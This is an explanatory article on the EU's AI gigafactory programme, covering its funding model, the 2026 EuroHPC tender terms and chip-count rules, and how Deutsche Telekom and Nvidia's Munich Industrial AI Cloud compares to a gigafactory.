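# Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud and the EU's AI gigafactory programme

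## How the EU came to plan AI gigafactories

In European Union usage, an AI gigafactory is a very large computing centre for artificial intelligence that private companies mostly pay for, with financial help from the EU. The EU announced its plan for these centres in February 2025. In February 2026, Deutsche Telekom opened the Industrial AI Cloud in Munich, a privately funded AI computing service built with the American chip maker Nvidia. The two companies presented it as a step towards a gigafactory. The EU opened a formal competition to choose the gigafactories in July 2026.

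### Why the chips have to stand together

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of billions of numbers called parameters. In training, a computer works through vast amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the model's output is good. This takes a great many simple calculations, and a large share of them can run in parallel, so developers use GPUs, or AI chips, which are processors that can do many calculations at once.

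One GPU would need centuries to train a large model, so developers split the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. If the connection between them is slow, expensive chips sit idle. The usual solution is to put the chips close together on a very fast network and bring enough electricity and cooling to that site.

Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular use, and inference, which runs the finished model for its users, are less demanding than training a very large model. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) gives training, fine-tuning and inference as reasons to build more computing power. That seems right, but only training very large models takes something like 100,000 chips in one place. A machine builder that wants to run an existing model on its own production data can manage with far fewer.

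### EuroHPC and the EU AI factories

When the EU began planning AI gigafactories, it already had a body for buying supercomputers jointly with participating states, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), set up in 2018. Some of those states, such as Norway, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, are outside the EU. EuroHPC has installed or ordered 12 supercomputers. The highest-ranked, JUPITER in the west German town of Jülich, came fifth in the world list of November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

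In June 2024 the EU changed EuroHPC's founding regulation so that EuroHPC could also acquire, upgrade and operate "AI factories". An EU AI factory is a service, usually consisting of a public supercomputer suited to AI and people who help users prepare their data, choose their tools and learn to use the machine. Researchers, public authorities and companies of any size can apply, but start-ups and small and medium-sized firms get priority.

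EuroHPC chose seven of these centres in December 2024, six more in March 2025 and another six that October, for a total of 19 (EuroHPC JU, 2025). There are also 13 "antennas", which give local users remote access to a supercomputer elsewhere.

Germany has two EU AI factories. HammerHAI, from the first group, is based at the High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart and focuses on engineering, manufacturing and the car industry. The JUPITER AI Factory (JAIF) came in the second group. Forschungszentrum Jülich, the research centre that houses JUPITER, leads it.

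In March 2026 EuroHPC JU signed a contract for HammerHAI's new supercomputer in Stuttgart, with a budget of €55 million that includes installation and maintenance (EuroHPC JU, 2026). EuroHPC pays half, the German federal government and the state of Baden-Württemberg pay the other half, and eligible users pay nothing. The Commission estimates that a single gigafactory needs an investment of at least €4–5 billion, according to the think tank Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). The Stuttgart budget covers only the machine, but the two projects still differ in how they can be funded. A ministry can buy a supercomputer like HammerHAI's out of its research budget, whereas a gigafactory needs investors, who in turn need paying customers.

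### Paris, February 2025

On 11 February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the original plan was to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for four gigafactories. Each would have about 100,000 of the latest AI chips, roughly four times as many as in the EU AI factories then under construction. Von der Leyen compared the project to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states run together, and said it would serve all scientists and companies, "not just the biggest".

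Much of the confusion about the programme's size comes from the word "mobilise". The €200 billion that the Commission says it will mobilise is the total it hopes public bodies, banks and companies will contribute between them, not the amount it will spend itself. *AI Continent Action Plan*, a timeline of the programme by the think tank Open Future, describes InvestAI's own contribution to that total as a top-up of €50 billion, which was also money to be mobilised.

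The €20 billion was also a target, although the launch announcement called it a "new European fund". Two months later the Commission described a facility "with a view to mobilise" that amount. The European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending bank, later overstated this by writing that the Commission had "committed" €20 billion.

The EU has a seven-year budget, currently for 2021 to 2027, and can only fund a project through a programme that has a legal basis and money left. The Commission named three existing programmes as the first sources for InvestAI: Digital Europe, which pays for putting digital technology to use; Horizon Europe, which pays for research; and InvestEU, which backs loans and investments with guarantees. Member states could add some of their cohesion funds, which are meant for poorer regions. The announcement included no amount for any of these sources. In July 2025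 the Commission listed Horizon Europe, Digital Europe and the Connecting Europe Facility, which funds transport, energy and digital networks, as sources for the gigafactories. Draft slides that EuroHPC JU prepared in mid-2025 still included securing the budget among the next steps.

The first idea for attracting a large amount of private money with limited public money was a layered fund. Investors in such a fund hold shares with different levels of risk and return, and the EU budget makes the investment safer for the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a centre costs €5 billion but turns out to be worth only €4 billion. If public money covers the first €1 billion of losses, the private investors lose nothing. This protection may persuade them to invest in a project they would otherwise have refused, but the public bears the loss if customers do not come.

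### From a speech to a plan

The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of 9 April 2025 said that the largest EU AI factories had up to 25,000 advanced processors and that a gigafactory would have more than 100,000. It also moved towards a different funding model, with an example in which the EU and the member states would provide direct grants, private companies would finance the rest, and InvestAI might reduce their risk. (By 2026 this had changed again, and public bodies now support a gigafactory by buying time on its computers.) The Commission expected EuroHPC to publish the official call for bids in the last quarter of 2025.

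EuroHPC's rules did not yet allow for gigafactories, so in July 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment, which the member states adopted in January 2026 as Regulation 2026/150. In April 2025 the Commission had written that supercomputers with up to 25,000 processors played an essential role in training the current generation of AI models. In July, when the Commission had to justify the amendment, its *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) described the same number of processors as enough "only to develop middle-range AI models".

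The Commission also did not carry out an impact assessment, the study of costs, benefits and alternatives that normally accompanies a major EU proposal. It argued that the amendment was narrow and that there was no other way to keep the promise von der Leyen had made in Paris. It had consulted governments, companies and the EIB, and had asked potential builders what they wanted to build. Such consultation is useful for designing a programme, but it is weak evidence of how many centres Europe needs, if any, because potential builders are unlikely to say that the centres are unnecessary.

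### What the expressions of interest were worth

The call for expressions of interest ran from 9 April to 20 June 2025. It asked groups of companies to describe their partners, budget, location, computing performance, technical design and environmental plans, and to show that the project was feasible. The response far exceeded the Commission's expectations. The European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025) reports 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states. The respondents included data centre operators, telecoms companies, power suppliers and financial investors, and together they expected to buy at least three million GPUs. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said they were ready to invest more than €230 billion (Euronews, 2025).

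The figure of 76 proposals is better than the 77 on a later European Commission project page. The Commission published the lower figure ten days after the deadline, and EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations* also gives it. The later page also dates the Paris announcement to 9 February, two days too early.

None of these proposals bound anyone. Virkkunen stressed that they were not formal applications, according to Eunews (2025), and that they would only help the Commission and the member states draw up a non-binding list of candidates. A company that sent one in did not have to build anything, spend anything or even bid later. The Commission, for its part, promised no money and did not have to choose from the list. What respondents did get was a conversation with the Commission while it was still designing the programme and, later, a chance of advice from the EIB. The names stayed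 confidential unless a company chose to reveal its own plans, as several German ones did. (Confusingly, the regulation of 2026 uses "call for expression of interest" for the formal, binding competition as well. The round of 2025 was a separate and informal exercise.)

The €230 billion is best read as a measure of enthusiasm, since Virkkunen herself said that not all of the projects would materialise. The three million GPUs average out to about 40,000 for each of the 76 proposals, well under half of what the Commission wanted in a gigafactory. The investment averages about €3 billion per proposal, less than the Commission later estimated a gigafactory would cost. Both totals are minimums, and the averages could hide a few very large projects among many small ones, but a good share of the respondents seem to have had something smaller than a gigafactory in mind.

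Another reason the response doesn't prove demand is that the call drew offers to build computing centres, which don't show that anyone will rent the chips.

### The bank

The EIB's role was to help turn some of these ideas into projects that a lender would accept. Sources seem to disagree about when it agreed to do this. The Commission's timeline lists a memorandum of understanding on 22 October 2025, but ERA Portal Austria's *EC and EIB sign Memorandum of Understanding to support AI Gigafactories* (2025) reports that Virkkunen and the bank's president, Nadia Calviño, signed it on 4 December. There were probably two signings, because Table.Media's *AI Gigafactories* (2025) reported on 23 October that the Commission and the bank had signed a declaration of intent. The December event would then have been the public signing of the memorandum itself.

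The agreement committed the European Investment Bank only to advise projects and to "explore possibilities" of adding loans to the public grants, and it named no sum for those loans (EIB, *EIB Group and European Commission join forces to finance AI gigafactories*, 2025). Twelve days after the December signing, EuroHPC restricted the advice to a few mature projects (EuroHPC JU, *European Investment Bank (EIB) Project Advisory Support for AI Gigafactories*, 2025). To qualify, a group needed an established consortium, a developed business model and advanced plans for its site, technology and likely customers, requirements that many of the 76 can't have met.

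By then the official call was late. The Commission had planned it for the end of 2025, but in December the date under discussion was early 2026. In answers to prospective bidders, EuroHPC JU gave the date as "February 2026 or later". Before EuroHPC could open the competition, participating states had to sign a joint purchasing agreement, and any state that hoped to host a gigafactory had to commit to paying a share. Eighteen member states, including Germany, had signed by the time the tender opened on 30 July 2026.

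### Four, five, seven

The planned number of sites grew from four in Paris in February 2025 to "up to 5" in the Action Plan that April, and was still up to five when the EIB signed in December. The July 2026 tender is for up to seven, as EuroHPC announced in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* links the last increase to the strong response in 2025.

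The EU raised the planned number of gigafactories from four to seven, but it also changed the definition. According to Open Future's timeline, only three of the seven have to reach 100,000 chips, and the minimum for the other four is 75,000. By the standard of the Paris speech, the guaranteed number of full-size gigafactories has fallen from four to three at most.

The planned funding has also grown, from €20 billion to €30 billion, though the amount per site has fallen from €5 billion to a little over €4 billion. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU information site, the new total consists of up to €10 billion from the EU and the member states and €20 billion from private investors. This €20 billion is the amount the Commission hopes private investors will add, whereas the €20 billion announced in 2025 was the target for the whole InvestAI facility.

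Very little of the public funding was certain when bidding began. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, put the money committed at about €1 billion. Open Future gives the same figure for the EU's firm contribution, which the member states are to match. EuroHPC expects most of the public funds to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which the member states had not yet agreed on.

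## How the 2026 tender pays for a gigafactory

Under the tender, public bodies support a gigafactory by becoming its customers. A consortium, usually of companies, raises the money, builds the site and runs it. The EU and the participating states promise to buy some of its compute access time, which is the right to use a share of the chips for a period. They start paying once the site is running.

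*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) allows the EU either to cover up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure or, as in this tender, to promise to buy access time worth up to the same amount. Either way, one or more participating states have to contribute at least as much as the EU, and the consortium pays for everything else, including the running costs. If the EU had chosen to help pay for the infrastructure directly, EuroHPC JU would also have owned part of the computers for at least five years.

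A purchase is harder for the consortium than a construction grant, which would arrive while the consortium was paying for the chips. A purchase brings in no money until the site opens, so the consortium has to finance everything up to then itself and pay interest on whatever it borrows. The public side takes less risk, since it pays nothing if the site never opens. Investors get less protection than they would have had under the layered fund of 2025, in which public money would have absorbed the first losses. Now the public customer pays only for what it buys, and investors bear the loss if other customers stay away. They do get a long contract with a reliable payer, which they can show to a bank.

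### From signature to payment

A winning consortium signs a framework contract, which sets the general terms for six and a half years, and a first specific contract, which covers phase-one purchases. According to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the consortium then has at most 18 months to get the first chips running. Once the site passes a technical audit, the public buyers pay in instalments for five years.

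Phase two begins only if the EU finds more money in its next long-term budget. The buyers would then sign further contracts, and the consortium would have up to 12 months to expand the site to full size.

In a medium-sized gigafactory, half of the access time the buyers first purchase is for a managed platform on which developers can train and adapt models, and the other half is for finished services, such as a translation tool or a ready-to-use model. In a large one, the split is 60 to 40. The finished services are for public authorities and small firms without AI specialists. Under the regulation, public bodies can use the EU's share of the time for free, as can small and medium-sized firms and fast-growing young companies for their innovation work.

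Bidders compete partly on price. They have to quote an hourly rate for each type of chip and service, which EuroHPC adjusts for the chips' performance to compare bids. EuroHPC expects the discount a large customer would get for a long commitment, and the price for the same amount of computing must not rise in phase two. So a consortium shouldn't expect a generous margin on its public contract, but the income is certain.

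### How many chips

The tender has room for four medium-sized sites and three large ones. A medium site needs at least 25,000 chips in phase one and 75,000 after phase two, and a large site needs 40,000 and then 100,000. Reports of the required size differ widely because they take different figures from these rules. Some give 100,000 chips, others 25,000 or 40,000, and others three or four times the size of the strongest EU AI factory. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) correctly gives the final sizes but omits the sizes required when the sites open.

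The phrase "three to four times" comes from the regulation. EuroHPC treats JUPITER in Jülich as the strongest EU AI factory and puts it at around 24,000 chips. Three to four times that is 72,000 to 96,000 chips, slightly below the two final sizes. A medium gigafactory can therefore open with about as many chips as JUPITER has today.

These numbers are in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. The H100 is an Nvidia processor from 2022, and a newer chip that is as powerful as four H100s counts as four. EuroHPC JU stresses that the H100 is only a unit of measurement and that it wants bidders to install the latest hardware, but a consortium that does so can reach 100,000 with far fewer chips. In Paris in February 2025, the Commission had spoken of about 100,000 of the latest chips per site. The figure for the large class is still 100,000, but it now represents less computing power.

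A consortium may reach 100,000 H100-equivalents by combining several sites into one gigafactory, provided that they work as a single system and one of them has at least 75,000. EuroHPC gives the example of a project with 75,000 in one country and 50,000 in another, which would count as large. Using several sites makes it easier to find land and electricity. Splitting the hardware hardly matters for running finished models, but it does matter for training a very large one. Under these rules, the EU could fill all three places for large gigafactories without getting a single site of 100,000.

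The tender requires 120 megawatts of electrical power for a medium site and 150 for a large one by the end of phase two, although a bidder can justify a lower figure. As a guide for phase one, EuroHPC gives 15 to 30 megawatts for a medium site and 20 to 50 for a large one.

### The sums

| | Medium site (up to four) | Large site (up to three) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size in phase one, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
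| Minimum size after phase two | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money in phase one | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money in phase two | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| EU and states together, both phases | up to €1 billion | up to €2 billion |
| Computing infrastructure needed for the full amount | about €2.9 billion | about €5.9 billion |

In phase one, the EU provides €100 million for each of four medium sites and €200 million for each of three large ones, or €1 billion in total. Phase two would add €1.6 billion for the medium sites and €2.4 billion for the large ones, bringing the EU's total to €5 billion. The states have to match this, which would bring the public purchases to €10 billion.

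The last row of the table follows from the 17% limit. If €500 million may be no more than 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure, that infrastructure has to cost at least €2.9 billion. For €1 billion the minimum is €5.9 billion, and for all seven sites it is about €29 billion. This is probably where the Commission's headline figure of €30 billion comes from, since €10 billion of public money would leave just under €20 billion for private investors. At the 17% limit, the consortia have to raise about €5.9 billion of the €29 billion for phase one, before the public buyers pay anything. They need the rest only if phase two goes ahead, and by then the payments for phase one should have begun. Buildings, site preparation and general utilities are additional costs, because the 17% applies only to the computing infrastructure.

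A site that stays at the minimum size may well get less than the maximum funding. To receive its full €100 million in phase one, a medium site of 25,000 H100-equivalents has to spend about €23,500 on each, including surrounding equipment. In phase two it adds 50,000 more and would have to spend €47,000 on each to receive another €400 million. For a large site, the required spending per H100-equivalent would rise from about €29,000 in phase one to €78,000 in phase two. The same amount of computing normally gets cheaper as new chips come out, so a consortium that wants all the money will probably have to build well beyond the minimum. EuroHPC allows this but pays nothing above the maximum.

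The EU and the states together buy access time worth at most 34% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure. If, for illustration, buildings, electricity, staff and interest over five years cost as much as the computing infrastructure, the public purchases would cover 17% of the total cost. The consortium would have to find other customers to cover the remaining 83%.

Even this assumes that phase two goes ahead. Only the first €1 billion of EU money is firm. The other €4 billion depends on the next long-term budget and on the creation of a successor to EuroHPC JU. If that money doesn't come through, the seven sites together have to provide only 220,000 H100-equivalents instead of 600,000.

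A medium site can therefore count on €200 million in public funding, or €40 million a year for five years. That is 4 to 5% of the estimated minimum investment of €4–5 billion. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the consortium doesn't have to build the whole site in phase one. But it must submit a binding plan for reaching full size, while the EU's figure for phase two is only an estimate. The deadline for the expansion starts only once the funding is available, so a consortium is unlikely to have to expand without public support. It still has to choose a site and secure a power supply large enough for the full-size gigafactory.

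According to Open Future, Annex 2 of the tender lists what each state has pledged, to show bidders how much national money is available. To support a medium site alone, Germany would have to pay at least €100 million in phase one and up to €500 million over both phases. The amounts are twice as high for a large site. Germany could also share the cost with other states. A government can't easily improve its candidate's chances by offering more, because EuroHPC reduces national contributions that exceed the EU's. A state that wants to buy additional computing time has to comply with EU state aid rules.

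### The moving deadline

EuroHPC first asked for bids by 12 November 2026, then extended the deadline to 3 December. On 5 November it moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 but kept 3 December for large ones. The later date was meant to give member states time to complete their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

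The states' commitments had been a weak point from the start. Before the tender opened, EuroHPC JU had told prospective bidders that a state without a finished 2026 budget could make a provisional promise if it made a firm one six weeks before bids were due. Under the original deadline, the firm promise would have been due on 1 October. If the rule still applies, states that want a medium site now have until 24 December.

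Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA tras no recibir ofertas* (2026) reported on 22 October that Brussels had extended the deadline after receiving no bids. This is very weak evidence that the bidders were the problem, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and companies putting together a project worth billions have no reason to submit early. They may still be negotiating with banks and customers, or waiting for their government's commitment. An early bid would not have counted anyway, because when EuroHPC split the deadlines in November, it discarded everything in its system, including finished bids, and asked for new submissions.

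Companies were preparing to bid. One group includes the network equipment maker Nokia and the telecoms operator Telia, Stan (2026) reported in mid-November in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*. In the Czech Republic, the infrastructure company České Radiokomunikace wants to extend a data centre it is building near Prague. It has signed agreements with the Spanish company Multiverse Computing and the German company Polarise, which together want to take tens of megawatts, according to Sedlák in *Sliby vs. realita*. Jan Kavalírek, who works on the Czech project, called the latest unexpected delay not very professional. A bidder has to keep its partners, customers and construction plan in place during such delays.

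EuroHPC had apparently not published the number of bids for large sites in the first two days after the 3 December deadline. A low number would be more informative than the zero in October, but it would still be unclear whether companies disliked the terms or simply preferred the medium class.

The original plan was to choose the winners by early 2027 and start building that year. That schedule now looks tight for the medium sites, whose bids EuroHPC can't start comparing until February. If a consortium signed in mid-2027 and used its full 18 months, the site would open around the end of 2028, and the first public payment would come almost four years after von der Leyen's speech in Paris.

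### Hyperscalers as customers

One aim of the programme is sovereignty, which EuroHPC takes to mean that Europeans control the key technology and that foreign governments can't access the data or interfere with the site. A gigafactory must therefore be in the EU, and the consortium's lead company must be under European control. Qualified staff must run the critical systems from inside the EU, and data from the site's core operations must stay there. A public board must approve major changes of ownership and any sensitive agreement to give non-EU companies access to the computers.

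American companies may still take part. EuroHPC admits firms from all countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, as long as they don't lead the consortium or host the site. They may also be anchor customers, large customers whose advance commitment makes a project easier to finance. EuroHPC gives hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as an example. An anchor customer may run its part of the capacity its own way, and the services it sells from there may fall outside the sovereignty conditions.

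Open Future objects that the companies with enough demand to fill a gigafactory probably include those the EU wants to depend on less. European data centre operators already like to rent new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because a contract with one of them brings a faster return. The tender gives bidders a similar incentive, because they have to show customer interest, for instance with letters of intent or signed contracts, and one hyperscaler such as Amazon can show more demand than a hundred machine builders.

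EuroHPC lets a gigafactory start with a few large customers if the bidder presents a "clear, proportionate and time-bound strategy" for reaching a broader European market. It seems to reason, fairly, that a site that opens with American tenants can take on European ones later, while a site that never finds financing can't serve anyone. EuroHPC also requires the operator to screen all users, including those of a hyperscaler, and to prevent data from leaking through the underlying infrastructure. But bidders propose their own timetable for winning European customers, and such a plan is hard to enforce once a hyperscaler has rented most of the chips for several years.

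In March, before the tender opened, the German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) had called for a stricter rule, under which EuroHPC would exclude any consortium where hyperscalers from outside Europe have a dominant or controlling position. The requirement for a European leader partly meets this demand. It does little about a company that stays out of the consortium and rents most of the capacity, since such a customer can have a lot of influence without owning any shares.

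Open Future has a second doubt, which would remain even if every customer were European. By supporting very large centres ahead of demand, the EU is betting that European companies and researchers will want computing on this scale, when they may need smaller models and sites. Because the public sector buys only a small share of the capacity, taxpayers can lose less on this bet, but the centres depend more on hyperscalers to rent the rest.

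### American chips

The other common objection, which Stan raised when the tender opened, is that the chips would still be American. The Commission doesn't really dispute this. It has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that the consortia can get the hardware they need, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*. These letters may help with supply, but the US government decides on export restrictions. If it stops deliveries, a European operator could be unable to replace its processors, even if it keeps its customers' data under European law.

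The European Commission argues that the gigafactories will help to create an alternative, because their large and predictable demand should encourage European companies to design AI processors and, later, to manufacture them in Europe. This could work in principle, since chip designers can raise money more easily when they have likely buyers. However, the tender does not require anyone to buy European chips. EuroHPC encourages bidders to consider European hardware by phase two, if they think it is mature and competitive enough, and part of the procurement may go to European start-ups. It also rewards bids that use the most advanced chips available and offer a low price for their performance, which for now favours the American suppliers.

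EuroHPC is firmer about software. It expects each gigafactory to be running European-controlled cloud and AI software within four years of opening, built as far as possible on open-source programs. That is more realistic than a European processor on the same schedule, because an operator can replace software step by step on machines it already owns.

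## What the Munich facility is, and in what sense it is a step

Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia announced plans on 13 June 2025 for an "industrial AI cloud" with 10,000 GPUs for European manufacturers, which became the Munich facility. The announcement came a week before the EU's deadline for expressions of interest and more than a year before the tender opened. According to *AI Turbo for gigafactories* (2025), which Telekom's IT subsidiary T-Systems published for business customers, the cloud would "pave the way for the AI Gigafactory".

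*NVIDIA and Deutsche Telekom Partner to Advance Germany's Sovereign AI*, a post by Hacker on Nvidia's blog, called the project a "speedboat" towards gigafactories. The next step would be a 100,000-GPU programme backed by the EU, Germany and partners, which Nvidia expected to go online in 2027. The EU was still collecting ideas at the time.

By the launch event in Berlin on 4 November 2025, Telekom had separated the Munich project from the EU one. Schindera's *AI sovereignty for Germany and Europe*, a company press release, said the Munich work was going ahead "independently of the EU project". Telekom still described Munich as a speedboat, but now for companies that wanted to use AI straight away. A second release that day, Schindera's *For a sovereign Germany*, stressed that Munich was a "purely private-sector initiative".

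Some link to a gigafactory remained. Ferri Abolhassan, who runs T-Systems and sits on Telekom's board, wrote in an article about the launch that the partners were also "laying the foundation for an AI Gigafactory on German soil". The news agency dpa reported that Telekom hoped the facility would be part of the EU programme, according to ARY News' *Nvidia, Deutsche Telekom to build €1-billion AI data centre in Munich* (2025). That contradicts Telekom's release, and the agency may have mixed up the Munich facility with Telekom's separate interest in a gigafactory.

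The companies used the EU programme's slow pace as a selling point for the Munich facility. T-Systems' sales flyer *Ready to scale AI smarter?* (2025) gave 2027 as the target date for the gigafactories and called the wait "clearly too long". Michel Boutouil, head of the data centre company Polarise, a partner in the project, said, "We cannot wait for the EU Gigafactories" (Polarise, 2025).

Telekom's press release for the facility's opening in February 2026, Kühn's *Germany's first AI factory for industry officially goes into operation in Munich*, mentions gigafactories only in a statement from a partner. Cedrik Neike, a board member of the engineering group Siemens, said Telekom would be among the first to test Siemens's blueprints for gigafactories.

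### An old bank's data centre

The facility opened on 4 February 2026, according to the Bavarian government's *Gigantische KI-Fabrik eröffnet in München* (2026). It is in the Tucherpark, a 1960s office district in Munich, in a former HypoVereinsbank data centre that the partners gutted and rebuilt. The building extends more than five floors underground beside the Eisbach stream, whose water cools it. Telekom says the site runs entirely on renewable electricity and its waste heat will later heat the whole district.

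Telekom advertised the project as "from idea to launch in six months", but the launch came almost eight months after the June announcement. In *Telekom data center to boost German AI performance by half*, heise online reported from the opening that customers had rented the first servers but the four server rooms were far from complete. This is still very quick for a data centre. Reusing the building and using Polarise's "AI Pods", which the company describes as small data centres within a data centre, both helped. Hirschfeld (2026), in *Is this Germany's most advanced AI factory?*, counted 14 pods with 512 GPUs each, for a total of 7,168.

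Telekom gives the total as nearly 10,000 GPUs, all from Nvidia's Blackwell generation but of two classes. The B200 systems have fast connections between their chips and are suited to training and running large AI models. The RTX PRO 6000 servers use chips that are also good at graphics, such as those for a digital twin, a detailed computer model of a factory or machine on which engineers can test changes. The roughly 2,800 GPUs not included in the pod count may be RTX cards in other racks, but Telekom's releases don't give the split.

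Nvidia supplies the chips, the network that connects them and much of the software. According to heise online, Polarise designed the power supply and the rest of the special infrastructure, and also installs and operates the hardware. T-Systems runs the service over Telekom's network and sells it. The German software company SAP adds its platform for business applications, mainly to attract public authorities and companies that already use SAP. The project cost about €1 billion. *ITC Giants Pair to Build Massive Sovereign German Data Center*, published by Germany's trade promotion agency GTAI, describes this as a joint investment by Nvidia and Telekom but doesn't give each company's share.

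Telekom puts the computing power at 0.5 exaflops, or half a billion billion calculations per second. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many binary digits the chip uses for each number (its numerical precision). Physics simulations often need 64, while AI models can manage with 16, eight or even four, and a chip can do far more of these less precise calculations in the same time.

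Telekom does not state the precision. Half an exaflop spread over 10,000 chips is 50 trillion calculations per second each, whereas a B200 can do several thousand trillion with eight-digit numbers. The figure must therefore refer to high-precision arithmetic, and it greatly understates what the site can do for AI. (Telekom made up for this at the opening by claiming that all 450 million EU citizens could use a chatbot there at the same time. That is 45,000 people per chip, so most of them would have to be thinking about their next question.)

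### From a third full to sold out

At the opening, existing customers were using "over a third" of the capacity, according to Kühn. The rooms were unfinished, so it isn't clear whether this referred to the planned chips or those already running. Later in 2026, Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, said the existing capacity was largely in use and the company would add more, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Medienbriefing Digitale Souveränität*.

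On 9 November, Abolhassan told a press conference, "We are sold out", as Bernhard reported in *Ausverkauft*. Telekom announced the same day that it would spend nearly €250 million to double the number of chips and raise the facility's power to 20 megawatts. The new chips are B300s, successors to the B200.

These numbers don't fit together well. Höttges had earlier spoken of increasing from 10,000 to 20,000 processors, according to osna.fm's *Telekom Doubles AI Server Power in Munich*. That would leave one kilowatt for each chip, including its share of the server and the cooling, but a B200 system with eight chips can draw about 14 kilowatts, or almost 1.8 per chip. The price of €25,000 per additional chip also looks low for this class of hardware, even with the building already in place. Telekom did not give the exact number of new chips in November, so the doubling may be approximate.

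The users include Siemens, the lorry maker Daimler Truck, the chemical park operator Currenta, the robotics companies Agile Robots and Wandelbots, the simulation company PhysicsX, and Noxtua, which makes AI for lawyers. Abolhassan said that Daimler Truck could now test new vehicle functions in less than a day instead of seven. Siemens is also a reseller, since it runs simulation software on the chips for its own customers.

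Another large user is SOOFI, a research project to train an open language model with about 100 billion parameters for European languages. Leibniz Universität Hannover, a public university, awarded Telekom the contract after an international tender.

Nine months is a short time to fill a new data centre, and Telekom is spending its own money on the expansion, which is further evidence of demand. However, a site can sell out at a discount, and T-Systems had advertised a "great price" and extra support for early customers. Some of the demand is also temporary, because a project like SOOFI needs far fewer chips once it has trained its model.

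Abolhassan said that customers mainly wanted "the Blackwell chips", and that the other cards were harder to sell and needed more explanation. The RTX cards are Blackwell chips too, so he presumably meant that the B200 systems were in demand and the RTX servers less so. The RTX servers may have sold out eventually, with more effort, or "sold out" may have referred mainly to the B200s. The weaker demand for RTX servers is a little awkward for a service that Telekom and Nvidia had promoted with digital twins and virtual factories. If anything, it is good news for a gigafactory, which would consist mainly of the kind of chips that sold easily.

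### What carries over to a gigafactory

In Nvidia's original comparison, Munich was a tenth of a gigafactory, with 10,000 chips against 100,000. The gap is smaller under the tender, which counts in H100-equivalents. If each Munich chip counts as two H100s, which is high for the RTX cards and probably a little low for the others, the first stage would come to 20,000 H100-equivalents. That is not far below the 25,000 with which a medium-sized gigafactory may open. If the expansion does double the number of chips, the facility would be well above that threshold.

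The planned 20 megawatts of electrical power also fall within the 15 to 30 that EuroHPC JU gives as a guide for a medium site's first phase. A medium gigafactory could therefore open at a scale similar to that of the expanded Munich facility.

A medium gigafactory must later grow to 75,000 H100-equivalents and, normally, 120 megawatts, six times what Munich will have. Munich can't grow that much because the Tucherpark site will be full after the expansion, as Höttges said in November. Telekom is already planning a third step, and Abolhassan claimed that customer interest could fill six or seven more floors, but the building doesn't have them. A gigafactory would have to be built elsewhere. Höttges would prefer Bavaria and thinks the gigafactory could need more than 100 megawatts, though Telekom has not decided to invest.

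The Munich facility is not the first phase of a gigafactory. It could perhaps be the smaller part of one, since a large gigafactory may combine several sites, but the main site would still have to be built. Telekom has also treated its gigafactory application as separate from the Munich expansion.

The Munich facility's funding is more like that of the planned EU gigafactories than the phrase "purely private-sector initiative" suggests. Bavaria's premier Markus Söder praised Munich as an investment without state funds, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Telekom verdoppelt KI-Rechenleistung in München*, and this seems to be true of the construction. But once the site was running, a public university became one of its customers. Under the EU tender, gigafactories would also have public customers, but the contracts would be much larger and operators would know about them before they started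 building.

Munich is a weaker precedent for financing a gigafactory. With the expansion, it will have cost about €1.25 billion, between a quarter and a third of the €4–5 billion that the Commission considers the minimum for a gigafactory. Heise online's *Telekom data center with 10,000 Nvidia GPUs being built in Munich* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the launch that €1 billion was not a huge sum for companies of this size. Two rich companies can start a project like that to see whether it works, but outside investors will want to see signed contracts before they put several billion euros into a gigafactory.

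Legally, the Munich facility is not a step towards an EU gigafactory. Telekom calls it an "AI factory", but it is not an EU AI factory, because EuroHPC did not select it. Nvidia also uses the term, and its chief executive often says that every manufacturer needs one factory for its products and another for the intelligence in them. Customers of the Munich facility have to pay, unlike eligible users of an EU AI factory. The facility gives Telekom no reserved place among the seven gigafactories, so it would have to bid for one like any other applicant.

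Munich's customers are a better reason to call it a step towards a gigafactory. A gigafactory in Germany would need manufacturers and software companies that are willing to pay for AI computing under European control, and Munich already has some. They can rent only the chips, add pre-trained models, or have T-Systems manage the whole service. Offering this range is useful preparation for the tender, in which the public buyers want finished services as well as a platform.

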